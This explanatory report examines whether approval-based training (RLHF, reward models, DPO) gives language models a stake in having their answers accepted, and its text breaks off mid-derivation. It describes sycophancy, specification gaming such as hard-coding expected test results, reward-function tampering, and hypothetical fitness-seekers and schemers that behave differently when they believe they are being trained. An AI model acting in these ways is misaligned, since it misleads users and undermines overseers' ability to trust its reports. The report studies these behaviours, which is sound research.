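# Do models trained on approval acquire a stake in having their outputs accepted?

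## What is the claim that machine answers are disinterested, and how are models trained on approval?

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Their developers also train them on approval. *Graders*, which can be people, other models or automatic tests, score the outputs, and training makes the kinds of output that score well more likely. This raises the question of whether a model acquires a stake in *acceptance*, meaning that a user or grader treats a particular output as right or good enough. Many people assume that a machine's answer is disinterested, since the machine gains nothing if they believe it.

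### The case for taking a machine at its word

The assumption starts from the sensible habit of discounting a witness who has something to gain. Parsons, in *Hume on Miracles*, quotes the philosopher David Hume on the suspicion we feel when witnesses "have an interest in what they affirm". American courts give jurors much the same advice. The Ninth Circuit's *6.9 Credibility of Witnesses* (2024), a model instruction for federal juries, lists the witness's interest in the outcome among the things a juror may weigh. It lists bias or prejudice separately, so a witness with nothing to gain can still be doubted.

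The argument continues that a machine has no money, career or pride that depends on being believed, so people need not allow for self-interest when judging its answers. A careful defender would accept that machines make errors, since thermometers break and programs have bugs, but would say these errors are not biased towards whatever gets the machine believed, because nothing inside it pushes them that way.

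The idea that machines are disinterested appealed to scientists long before computers. Daston and Galison (1992), in *The Image of Objectivity*, trace it to the second half of the nineteenth century, when the makers of scientific atlases turned to photographs and self-recording instruments to keep their own hopes and theories from influencing the images. Machines offered what Daston and Galison call "freedom from will", and the atlas makers considered it an advantage that a camera could not theorize or judge.

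Judges later reasoned in a similar way about computer output. In *State v. Armstead* (1983), a Louisiana court wrote that with a machine there is "no possibility of a conscious misrepresentation", and that inaccurate data can arise only if the machine is not working properly. Roth, in *Machine Testimony*, a 2017 law review article, agrees that machines have no feelings to misreport but rejects the conclusion, because a machine can work exactly as built and still mislead. Volkswagen engineers, for example, programmed diesel cars to report misleading emissions figures during pollution tests. More relevant here, a machine programmed to reach a goal can learn to give false information because doing so helps it reach that goal. Roth cites an experiment in which robots competing for food learned to suppress signals that would have led other robots to it. The law does not yet address this problem.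 In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which works on the US federal rules, recommended no action for the time being on a proposed rule for machine-generated evidence, and revised the draft instead.

Consumer research suggests that people act on the assumption that machines are disinterested. *Bad News?* (Garvey, Kim and Duhachek, 2023) compared reactions to offers from an AI agent and a human one. When an offer was worse than expected, people were more likely to buy, and more satisfied, if it came from the AI, because they inferred that the AI had no selfish intentions. A better-than-expected offer earned the AI less goodwill than it earned a human, because people saw no kindness behind it. In WXYZ's *Chatbots better than humans for delivering bad news, study finds*, Garvey summarized the popular view as "The A.I. is impartial," but a seller's AI agent acts on the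 seller's behalf, just as a human agent does.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested what happens when people know about an interest of that kind. Participants chose between two virtual index funds. One was certain to pay out more for the amount they were investing, but the fees made this hard to see. A chatbot promoted one fund, picked at random. Compared with no advice, the share of people choosing the better fund rose by 23.6 percentage points when the chatbot promoted it and fell by 29.3 points when the chatbot promoted the worse one. The chatbot's influence did not measurably shrink in another condition, where the researchers presented it as the bank's own and disclosed that the bank had a financial interest in the choice. This supports the folk claim less strongly than it may appear to, because the main conditions included human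 advisers on commission but none without, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have discounted a human adviser after the same disclosure. Participants may also have been persuaded because they found the chatbot's arguments good.

People don't always prefer machines, either. In *Machine Heuristic* (2019), a Penn State experiment with 160 people making airline reservations, participants gave their credit card details more readily to a machine agent than to a human one, but that finding has more to do with security than with disinterest. Dolan (2026), in *People trust human nurses more than AI*, reported a study in which people judged health advice from human nurses more credible than advice from AI, though whether the advice fit their intuitions often mattered more than its source.

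### An interested party can be sincere, and right

The folk claim depends on the idea of a conflict of interest, which is easy to confuse with dishonesty. The US National Academies define a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one. For a doctor, the primary interest might be the patient's health and the secondary one a fee. Because the definition describes the doctor's situation rather than conduct, the conflict exists before the doctor decides anything, and even if every decision turns out well.

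The influence need not be conscious either. Greubel and colleagues point to research on financial advisers who put their own money into the same costly products they recommend to clients. Such advisers presumably believe their own advice, so a client who checked only for lying would find nothing wrong and would still pay the fees.

An interested party may still be telling the truth. This mattered in *United States v. Solano* (2020), a Second Circuit appeal by a truck driver who had testified that he did not know of any drugs in the container he was collecting. The trial judge had told the jury that an interest in the outcome creates a motive to testify falsely. The appeals court threw out the conviction, relying on its earlier reasoning that a defendant has a deep interest in the verdict whether guilty or not, and that an innocent defendant has a motive to testify truthfully. The ruling rests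 on the presumption of innocence, which has no counterpart for software. But the distinction between wanting to be believed and gaining from a falsehood also applies to models. If graders approved only of true answers, training on approval would push a model towards the truth, so the effect of the training depends on what graders approve of.

### From predicting text to winning comparisons

Training begins with text prediction. Developers adjust a network's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives a higher probability to the words that come next in a huge collection of text. The result is a *base model*. Nobody has yet approved or disapproved of anything it has written, although the text it learned from includes plenty of advertising, argument and flattery.

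In the next stage, *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the base model learns to imitate example answers. Approval plays a part only in that someone thought these answers worth copying; the model's own attempts are not scored. Developers save a copy of the weights, called a *checkpoint*, and usually collect the next kind of data from it.

That data consists of comparisons. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes an early interface in which a rater chats with the model, receives two replies and marks a preference on an eight-point scale. The developers then reduce that rating to a choice of one reply over the other. The method is popular because picking the better of two answers is much easier than writing a good one. But Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense. It is only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. Many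 developers now have AI models make some of the comparisons, in which case "approval" is one model's judgment of another's text.

Human raters also miss errors, and an error that no rater notices doesn't lower an answer's rating. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) cites a study in which people checking a model's summaries overlooked more than half of the critical errors, even though they had no time limit.

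### The reward model

A company cannot ask a person to judge every one of the millions of outputs that training requires. It therefore trains a *reward model*, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. The standard way to turn choices into scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

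Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to it, $r(x,y)$ is the score that the reward model gives answer $y$, and the constant $e$ is about 2.718. The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. This probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 0.4 gives about 60%, and a gap of 1 gives about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices that raters made.

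The training signal is now a single number that predicts human approval. The formula has no term for truth, which affects the score only to the extent that raters noticed it and cared about it, or that it correlates with something they did notice. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) therefore treat the reward model as a target for optimisation and not as an accurate picture of human values. Casper and colleagues conclude that a model can exploit any gap between what is good and what people rate as good.

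### Reinforcement learning

In the last step of the classic recipe, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to raise the scores. Researchers call the model being adjusted a *policy*, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, which gives each possible answer $y$ a probability for each prompt $x$. The whole process of collecting comparisons, training the reward model and adjusting the language model is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

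Left unchecked, the policy would drift towards strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore charge it for moving away from its starting point. For each prompt, training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. In the second, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, usually the SFT checkpoint, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they part. The positive number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution:

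$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy $\pi^*$ takes the old probability of each answer and multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$. Dividing by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all possible answers, makes the new probabilities add up to one. This policy is optimal because the objective can be rewritten as $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The policy $\pi$ does not affect the first term, and the second is a penalty that is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

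Together, the two formulas show how a mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in a model. Suppose that raters prefer a pleasing answer to an accurate one 60% of the time, odds of 1.5 to 1, and that the reward model has learned this exactly. Training to the optimum multiplies the model's original odds of giving the pleasing answer rather than the accurate one by $1.5^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, this factor is 1.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is about 58, so if the accurate answer was originally four times as likely as the pleasing one, the pleasing answer becomes about fourteen times as likely as the accurate one. Real training only approximates the optimum, and if raters favour accuracy, the same arithmetic favours accuracy. Experiments have to determine whether raters do favour agreement and flattery.

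Some developers skip the separate reward model and use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the raters' choices, with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as the score in the Bradley–Terry formula. DPO aims at the same optimum as training with a reward model. The term *preference training* covers both methods.

### Automatic graders, and what happens after release

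For some tasks, a program can grade the answers by comparing a solution to a mathematics problem with the known one, or by running code against a set of tests. Lambert describes preference pairs built this way, with a correct answer chosen and an incorrect one rejected. Developers can also use the check directly as the reward, say 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. By the formula above, training then multiplies the odds of each passing answer against each failing one by $e^{1/\beta}$ and leaves the odds among passing answers unchanged.

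Approval now means passing a test, so a rater's preference for a pleasant tone no longer affects the reward. The reward is closely tied to correctness when the tests are complete, but if they are incomplete, code that passes without working gets the same reward as code that works.

All of this normally happens before a user asks anything. While a deployed model answers, its weights stay fixed. A user's objection can change the next reply because the conversation so far is part of the model's input, but a user's belief in an answer does not change the weights that produced it. Many products have thumbs-up buttons or ask users to pick between two replies. Lambert notes that, depending on the application, this feedback may train a later model or only help the company compare models.

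The folk claim is therefore right about the moment of answering, when the model receives no reward for convincing anyone. But its errors may still be biased in one direction, because every earlier comparison and test affected the weights that produce the answer.

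## What could it mean for a trained model to have a stake?

Someone has a stake in something if they stand to gain or lose by how it turns out. The philosopher Joel Feinberg defines an interest in those words in *Harm and Self-Interest*, and admits that the definition is circular, because anyone who uses it must already know what gaining and losing are. This rarely matters with people, since we roughly agree on what counts as a loss for them, but we have no such agreement about language models. Someone who says that a model "wants" approval may mean any of several things.

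### Four senses of a stake

An *approval-shaped bias* is a tendency to produce the kinds of output that won approval in training. Training only has to adjust the weights to create this bias, so a model can have it without carrying any information about raters or scores. The calculation in the previous section, where a 60% preference among raters became odds of fourteen to one for the pleasing answer, shows such a bias.

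*Reward-seeking* is behaviour that changes with what the model believes its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) reserve the term for models that represent the grader and act on their beliefs about it, so a model that only repeats what used to earn reward doesn't qualify. "Belief" here means information the model carries and uses, and doesn't imply consciousness. A model may be reward-seeking in some settings and not others. For example, it might rely on habits about what satisfies users in ordinary chat, but reason about graders in programming tasks that resemble its training.

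*Ownership bias* is a model's tendency to judge the same content more favourably when it appears as the model's own output. For this to happen, some cue that the content is its own must affect the model's judgment. The cue can be as simple as the answer appearing in the model's turn rather than the user's, so ownership bias does not require pride or a sense of self.

A *welfare interest* is a stake in the moral sense, meaning that things can go better or worse for whoever holds it. Feinberg uses the phrase more narrowly, for health, enough money and other things that people need whatever their goals are.

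These senses predict different behaviour when something about the situation changes.

| Sense | What it requires | The judge's known tastes change | Someone else gets the credit for the answer | The user objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-shaped bias | Weights that favour kinds of output approved in training | Old habits continue until further training | Same verdict, unless raters liked a different one | Gives way if raters liked that |
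| Reward-seeking | Beliefs about the grader that guide behaviour | Output follows the new tastes | Same verdict, unless the model thinks the grader cares who wrote it | Gives way if the model expects the grader to side with the objector |
| Ownership bias | A cue of authorship that raises the verdict | No change | Less favourable verdict | Defends the answer more than it would defend someone else's |
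| Welfare interest | Being something that can fare well or badly | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |

It is hard to test whether a model has a stake in approval by changing the grader's tastes. Raters generally like assistants that follow instructions, so a model that has only a bias shaped by approval may also adapt when its prompt describes what the grader likes. The test is more informative if the grader's tastes conflict with what the user asked for. Højmark and colleagues add that a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test and do what it thinks the tester wants, so their experiments instead change the model's beliefs through further training.

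For comparison, it is better to credit the answer to a stranger than to the user. If raters enjoyed hearing their own work praised, training will have taught the model to praise the user's work, so it could judge an answer more favorably when the user gets the credit, even if it has some ownership bias.

### Being approved of and being left standing

A stake in being approved of can conflict with a stake in having one's answer accepted. Suppose a model has said that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the user replies, without giving a reason, that it is Sydney. A model with a stake in the user's approval will tend to agree, while one with a stake in its answer being accepted will tend to repeat it. If both responses count as signs of self-interest, every model will seem self-interested, so a claim that a model has a stake needs to specify what the stake is in.

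An accurate model with no stake would also keep its answer of Canberra. To separate accuracy from attachment, we need a case in which the model was wrong. Suppose it answered Sydney, and the user objects and links to an Australian government page. A model driven by accuracy or approval would now change its answer, and only a model attached to its answer would keep it. A model that changes its answer in both cases looks approval-driven, and one that keeps its answer in both looks attached to its answers. If it keeps Canberra but abandons Sydney, we don't need to suppose that it has either kind of stake.

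One model could have both tendencies. It might give in whenever a user objects, yet rate its own answer above an identical one from a stranger when nobody is objecting. The user who objects may also not be the one grading the answer. A reward-seeking model that expects a grader to compare its final answer with an answer key should keep answering Canberra, however annoyed the user gets.

### Does reward become the goal?

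It is tempting to think that a system trained with reward must want reward. In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that this does not follow. The argument is easiest to see in the update rule of the simplest reinforcement learning methods:

$$\Delta\theta = \eta \; r(x,y)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\eta$ for a small step size. The last factor is the direction of weight change that makes answer $y$ more probable for prompt $x$. The reward $r$ sets how far the weights move in that direction, and a negative reward moves them the other way. But the model does not receive the reward as an input when it produces $y$. In Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, and this strengthening does not make the computation about reward if it was not already.

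Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The button strengthens the processes the robot is using at the time, which handle information about rubbish and bins. If the robot later learns what the button does and could press it itself, nothing in its training will have strengthened a tendency to act in order to get the button pressed. If its goal is now to tidy up, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press the button and neglect the rubbish.

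Selecting models for high reward need not produce models that want reward. Turner pointed out that evolution selected organisms for passing on their genes without producing organisms whose main aim is to do so. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always comes with it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours seeking red objects as strongly as seeking reward.

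Ringer makes a similar case in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*. Ringer thinks reinforcement learning is more like asking a hundred dogs to sit, killing the ones that don't and breeding from the ones that do, than like the common comparison of giving a dog a biscuit when it sits. The breeding eventually produces dogs that sit on command, although no dog ever got a biscuit. Ringer also discusses an experiment with a video game called CoinRun, in which an agent earned reward for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to the left, the agent kept running right, because training had selected for running right as much as for reaching the coin.

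Ringer does not conclude that training on approval is harmless. Such training can strengthen behaviour that raters would have rejected if they had known more, and it could produce a model that pursues an internal goal closely correlated with the raters' scores.

Critics raised several objections to Turner's argument. The most direct is that raters miss errors and tests have gaps, and in those cases a policy that picks whatever it expects to score well will outscore one that tries to do the task properly. Given enough training, the first policy should be favoured. How much this matters depends on whether the model ever tries the higher-scoring behaviour, since training cannot strengthen behaviour that never occurs. Turner had stressed that real agents, unlike those in the theorems about optimal learning, do not try everything.

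Another objection is that a simple training method can produce a network that does track reward. Suppose a gambling machine has two levers, and only the left one pays at first. A network that receives no information learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it after the payout moves to the right. But the same method can also train a network that has a memory and receives its past payouts as input. If the payout moves often enough during training, the finished network will switch levers after a few failures, even though its weights no longer change, because it has learned to adjust its choices to the rewards it observes.

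Language models also differ from Turner's robot in what they have learned before reinforcement learning begins. Their pretraining text includes a great deal about rewards, graders and AI systems that seek high scores. A thought such as "the grader will like this" can therefore occur early in reinforcement learning, and if the resulting answer scores well, training can strengthen the thought along with the answer.

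### Turner's revision and his test

Turner accepted this last point in 2025 and said he had not understood in 2022 what pretraining would contribute. He now considers reward-driven models more likely than he did then, partly because models may have picked up the stereotype that clever AIs want reward. But he still expects that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously make a model reward-driven. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, he argues that people had confused two kinds of behaviour. In *specification gaming*, a model finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well, such as writing the expected test results into its code. In *reward optimisation*, it tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the function that computes it. Turner thinks nearly all observed cases are specification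 gaming. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which its model Claude modified its own reward function in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

Turner's test for a reward optimiser is whether the model would reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. In his everyday example, the agent chooses between getting the reward of eating pizza without any pizza and eating pizza without any reward. For a public prediction, he set the threshold at choosing reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. The behaviour must come from standard training, without instructions to maximise reward or demonstrations of doing so, and the model must try to influence the reward signal itself.

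A model could fail this demanding test and still be reward-seeking in the sense used here. For example, it might fit every answer to what it believes the grader likes but never touch the scoring code. A commenter on Turner's essay also doubted that his distinction is natural, because a model that tampers with a function to make it return a good value could be said to be gaming the specification "make this function return a good value".

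A milder version of the test, which suits an assistant better, offers it a choice between a wrong answer that the grader will pass and a right answer that the grader will fail. A model might still choose the wrong answer out of a habit of flattery, without any belief about the grader, so the grader should have a preference that training never rewarded. The model's written reasoning can't settle the matter either. Turner notes that when a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may be using a loose phrase for doing well, imitating texts about AI, treating reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward itself.

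### Which motives could survive training?

Another commenter suggested drawing the chain of causes that leads to reward and asking which point on it a model is aiming at. Alex Mallen's *behavioural selection model* is built around such a chain. An answer earns a reward by passing a test or scoring well with a reward model. The reward strengthens the patterns of computation behind the answer, and those patterns then influence how the deployed model behaves, which has further effects in the world. Patterns that cause high-scoring behaviour tend to gain influence, whatever they are aiming at.

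In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Mallen uses this model to describe three families of motives that could all do very well in training. A *kludge* is a patchwork of separate drives, such as pleasing the user in chat and passing the tests in programming, that together earn a high reward. A *fitness-seeker* aims at reward or something close to it in the chain. A *schemer* pursues high scores as a means to some later consequence. In this report's terms, a kludge can consist entirely of approval-shaped biases, while fitness-seekers and schemers both seek reward at least some of the time. Højmark and colleagues likewise count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval as an end or only as a means.

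All three families can behave identically in training, so we can't tell them apart by their training scores. According to Mallen, one advantage of general motives is that the same aim works in many situations. On an unfamiliar kind of task, a kludge may have no suitable habit, whereas a fitness-seeker can work out what is likely to score well. But developers may use so few kinds of grader that a handful of habits is enough. Models also start with whatever they learned from text prediction, and real training stops well short of the highest possible reward.

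Mallen then divides fitness-seekers by what exactly they seek. A seeker of *reward on the episode* wants a high score for the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward. A seeker of *return on the action* cares only about the rewards that follow the present action:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Developers of language models commonly give a single reward at the end of an episode. In that case, if $\gamma$ is 1, every action's return equals the final reward, and the two types behave alike.

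Return on the action and reward on the episode can differ when rewards arrive partway through an episode. Suppose a rater scores each reply in a chat separately. By the second reply, the rater has already scored the first, so a model that seeks return on the action has no reason to protect its first reply, and will admit an error in it if it expects the rater to like the admission. The same is true of a model that seeks reward on the episode if developers reward checking an answer separately from giving it, because the check then counts as its own episode. A model can therefore have a strong stake in approval without being attached to its earlier answers.

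A seeker of *influence in deployment* wants its own tendencies to shape what the deployed model does, even if it gets less reward now. If developers credibly offered a high reward for behaviour that they would then train away, a seeker of reward on the episode would accept, but a seeker of influence would decline. By Turner's test, the seeker of influence might not count as a reward optimiser, although its influence depends heavily on its developers' approval. It might also defend an earlier answer if it expected that admitting an error would get the model withdrawn. This would look like ownership bias, but it would depend on the seeker's beliefs about what the developers will do, and should disappear if those beliefs change.

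Mallen also describes a model that sees itself as a helpful assistant but has come to think, through training, that users want whatever earns reward. Such a model resembles the financial advisers in the previous section who buy the costly products they recommend. It would behave much like a reward-seeker while sincerely trying to help.

Mallen says these types are idealised and expects real models to have mixed motives. His argument is about which motives could survive training, so it gives reasons to look for those motives but does not show that any existing model has them.

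### What could a model with fixed weights gain?

One objection to this is that a deployed model's weights are fixed, so it has nothing to gain or lose from whether a user believes it. Ringer's account extends the objection to training, where the weights change only after the model has answered, so any benefit would go to the altered model.

The objection is right that the model gains nothing, but a bias shaped by approval does not depend on gaining anything. In Ringer's analogy, the dogs at the end of the breeding programme sit on command although no dog was ever given a biscuit. Similarly, a model can keep producing the kinds of answer that raters liked long after rating has ended.

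Reward-seeking is harder to defend, because it depends on beliefs about a grader, and a model that knows it has been deployed might conclude that there is no grader. Højmark and colleagues say that what a reward-seeker tracks is then undefined. Mallen replies that the model may act as though it were still in training. He distinguishes fitness-seekers that *condition* on being in training from those that do not. If a model that doesn't condition thinks there is a 1% chance it is in training, it gives its wish for reward about a hundredth of the usual weight, and its other motives determine its behavior. A model that does condition acts as if it were certainly in training, even though it puts the chance at 1%.

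Training could favour conditioning, because a model that relaxes whenever it thinks it has been deployed will sometimes do so by mistake during training and lose reward. But Mallen notes that if the model is more confident of being deployed in real use than it ever was during training, then training never penalised relaxing at that level of confidence, and the habit of conditioning may be weak.

The network that switches levers also had fixed weights, yet it responded to payouts because they were part of its input. A user's thanks and complaints are likewise part of a model's input in a chat. If such reactions helped to predict scores during training, a model could have learned to treat them as signs of how it is doing and to adjust its next reply accordingly. It would then be working for the user's acceptance within the conversation, even though the conversation would never change its weights.

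### What a welfare interest would need

Acting as if something were at stake is different from having something to lose. Feinberg makes a related point about people. A football fan who has placed no bet may badly want a team to win, but for most fans this desire does not create an interest in the result, and if the team loses, they are disappointed but lose nothing themselves. For Feinberg, a goal gives a person an interest only if it rests on a fairly deep and stable want that the person can reasonably hope to fulfil and can do something about.

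On this account, a model would need wants of its own before having its outputs accepted could be in its interest. Some philosophers hold that certain things, such as a good character, are good for people whether or not they want them. But that view also applies only to beings that can be well or badly off. Many would say this requires a capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, while others would say real desires are enough.

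A model may favour what people approved of, pursue acceptance as a goal or prefer its own outputs, but none of these establishes that it has welfare interests, meaning that things can go better or worse for it. A program that ranks headlines by past clicks favours what readers approved of, and few people think the program is better off when readers click. A chess program represents winning and chooses moves that it calculates will lead there, but it does not obviously suffer when it loses. A programmer could also write a marking program that adds a point to any essay bearing the program's own name. These examples show that such behaviour is poor evidence of welfare interests, though they don't prove that language models lack them.

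Training might still create an interest. Feinberg observes that parents who raise a child to be good are partly creating new wants, and that this gives the child a stake in having a good character. Preference training could conceivably give a model a stake in approval in the same way. But a change in how often the model gives pleasing answers wouldn't show whether training had created a want or only a habit.

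### Indifferent to the truth

Other writers describe language models as indifferent to truth, and think it attributes too much to them to say they have an interest in acceptance. These writers draw on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between liars, who keep track of the truth in order to hide it, and bullshitters, who do not care whether what they say is true. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) applies this distinction to models trained with RLHF. DeVilling argues that raters prefer fluent, confident answers to admissions of ignorance, so training produces systems that make assertions without regard to the evidence, without needing any intention to deceive. The paper is conceptual and presents no new data. It also goes too far in claiming that truth has no effect on the reward, since raters catch some errors and automatic graders can reward correct answers directly.

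Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure indifference to truth. Their "Bullshit Index" compares what a model claims with what it appears to believe:

$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r_{pb}(p, y)|$$

$y$ is 1 if the model claims that a statement is true and 0 if it claims that the statement is false. The belief $p$ is the probability the model gives to the statement being true when the researchers put it as a multiple-choice question, and $r_{pb}$ is the correlation between $y$ and $p$. An index near 0 means that the model's claims depend closely on its beliefs, and an index near 1 means that they hardly depend on its beliefs. Because the formula ignores the correlation's sign, a model that consistently said the opposite of what it believed would also score near 0. This fits Frankfurt's idea that a liar is not indifferent to the truth.

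Liang and colleagues tested small Llama models as shopping assistants, before and after RLHF aimed at customers' immediate satisfaction. The customer wanted a product with a certain feature. The assistant had information that the cheapest product had the feature, information that it lacked it, or no information either way. For Llama-3-8b, the share of answers claiming that the feature was present changed as follows:

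| What the assistant knew | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by about 0.29. The models' answers to the multiple-choice questions changed much less than their claims did, so Liang and colleagues conclude that RLHF left the models' beliefs largely intact but made them less committed to reporting those beliefs. The change is large, even though multiple-choice probabilities are only a rough guide to what a model believes and the researchers had trained these small models towards short-term satisfaction.

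Claims that the feature was present became more common in all three conditions, and that is the answer a customer hopes to hear. Indifference to truth alone does not explain this shift, since it could have produced errors in either direction. Frankfurt's bullshitter also usually has an aim, such as making an impression, and ignores the truth because it doesn't matter for that aim. So a model can be indifferent to truth and biased towards acceptance at once. The experiment does not show that these models had any beliefs about who was judging them, since a habit of giving the answers that satisfied customers during training would produce the same figures.

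## Does training on approval make models agree with users?

When training rewarded customers' immediate satisfaction, the shopping assistants in the previous section learned to tell customers what they hoped to hear. Many researchers give the same explanation for *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. They say that raters like answers that agree with them, reward models learn to give such answers high scores, and policies then learn to produce them. If this is right, preference data should favour agreement even when the user is wrong, and models should become more sycophantic when they are trained on those data.

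### What raters and reward models favour

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence for this claim. The researchers first tested five assistants of the time, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave more positive feedback on an argument when the user claimed to like it. They also agreed with users who named the wrong author of a famous poem, although they could name the right one when asked. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, accuracy fell by as much as 27%.

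All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues examined some of that feedback. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 label how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. They then used a statistical model to predict from these labels which answer the rater had preferred. Its predictions were right about 71% of the time, roughly as often as those of a large reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's views was among the strongest predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that chance.

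The researchers also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They gave it 266 misconceptions, each with a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. The reward model scored this answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. That comparison favored the agreeing answer, which was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, while the correction offered no explanation. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers were judging replies to someone else's mistake and could not look anything up, so those who chose the agreeing answer may have found its argument convincing rather than liked being agreed with.

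Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy, but the 2023 analysis of preference data did not separate the two. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated them for three datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. For each comparison, they judged whether the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival, less agreeable, or tied with it, then subtracted the share of "less" from the share of "more". The gap was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a public website choose between two anonymous replies. It was 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collects judgments from five countries to study differences in values. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets.

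Many of the larger gaps also appeared where the user's claim was valid and deserved agreement. The datasets differed most when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Chatbot Arena voters then favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, the Anthropic raters favoured it by 3.4 points, and the Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Whether people reward flattery therefore depends on who is rating and what they have been asked to judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even deserved approval could mislead a model. If users in the data are usually right, training may link agreement in general with reward.

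Reward models vary just as widely. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often a user's wrong suggestion changed the result on questions where an open reward model would otherwise have scored the right answer highest. This happened on about 12% to 87% of those questions, across five reward models and four question sets. In the one family with two sizes built on the same kind of model, the suggestion changed the larger reward model's result less often on every set.

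### How a small preference becomes a large one

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a preference among raters reaches the finished model. Take a prompt in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree, $y_a$, and those that correct the user, $y_c$. Comparisons between two agreeing answers cannot tell a reward model whether agreement is better than correction. What matters is how raters judge mixed pairs, and Shapira and colleagues summarise this as

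$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(y_a \succ y_c \mid x)}{P(y_c \succ y_a \mid x)}\right]$$

$B(x)$ is the average log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer to the correcting one, taken over the answers the model gives before preference training. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices, $B(x)$ equals the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of correcting ones.

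Because $B(x)$ averages log-odds rather than counting wins, raters can favour agreement in most pairs and still teach the reward model to favour correction. Suppose that in nine pairs out of ten, raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, but in the tenth the agreeing answer is so bad that they choose it only 1% of the time. The first nine pairs add about 0.36 to the average and the tenth subtracts about 0.46, so the average favours correction.

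The next step is to train the policy on the scores. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, as explained in the opening section, which changes the odds of agreement as follows:

$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{agree})}{P_{\text{after}}(\text{correct})} = \frac{P_{\text{before}}(\text{agree})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{correct})} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{agree}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{correct}\big]}$$

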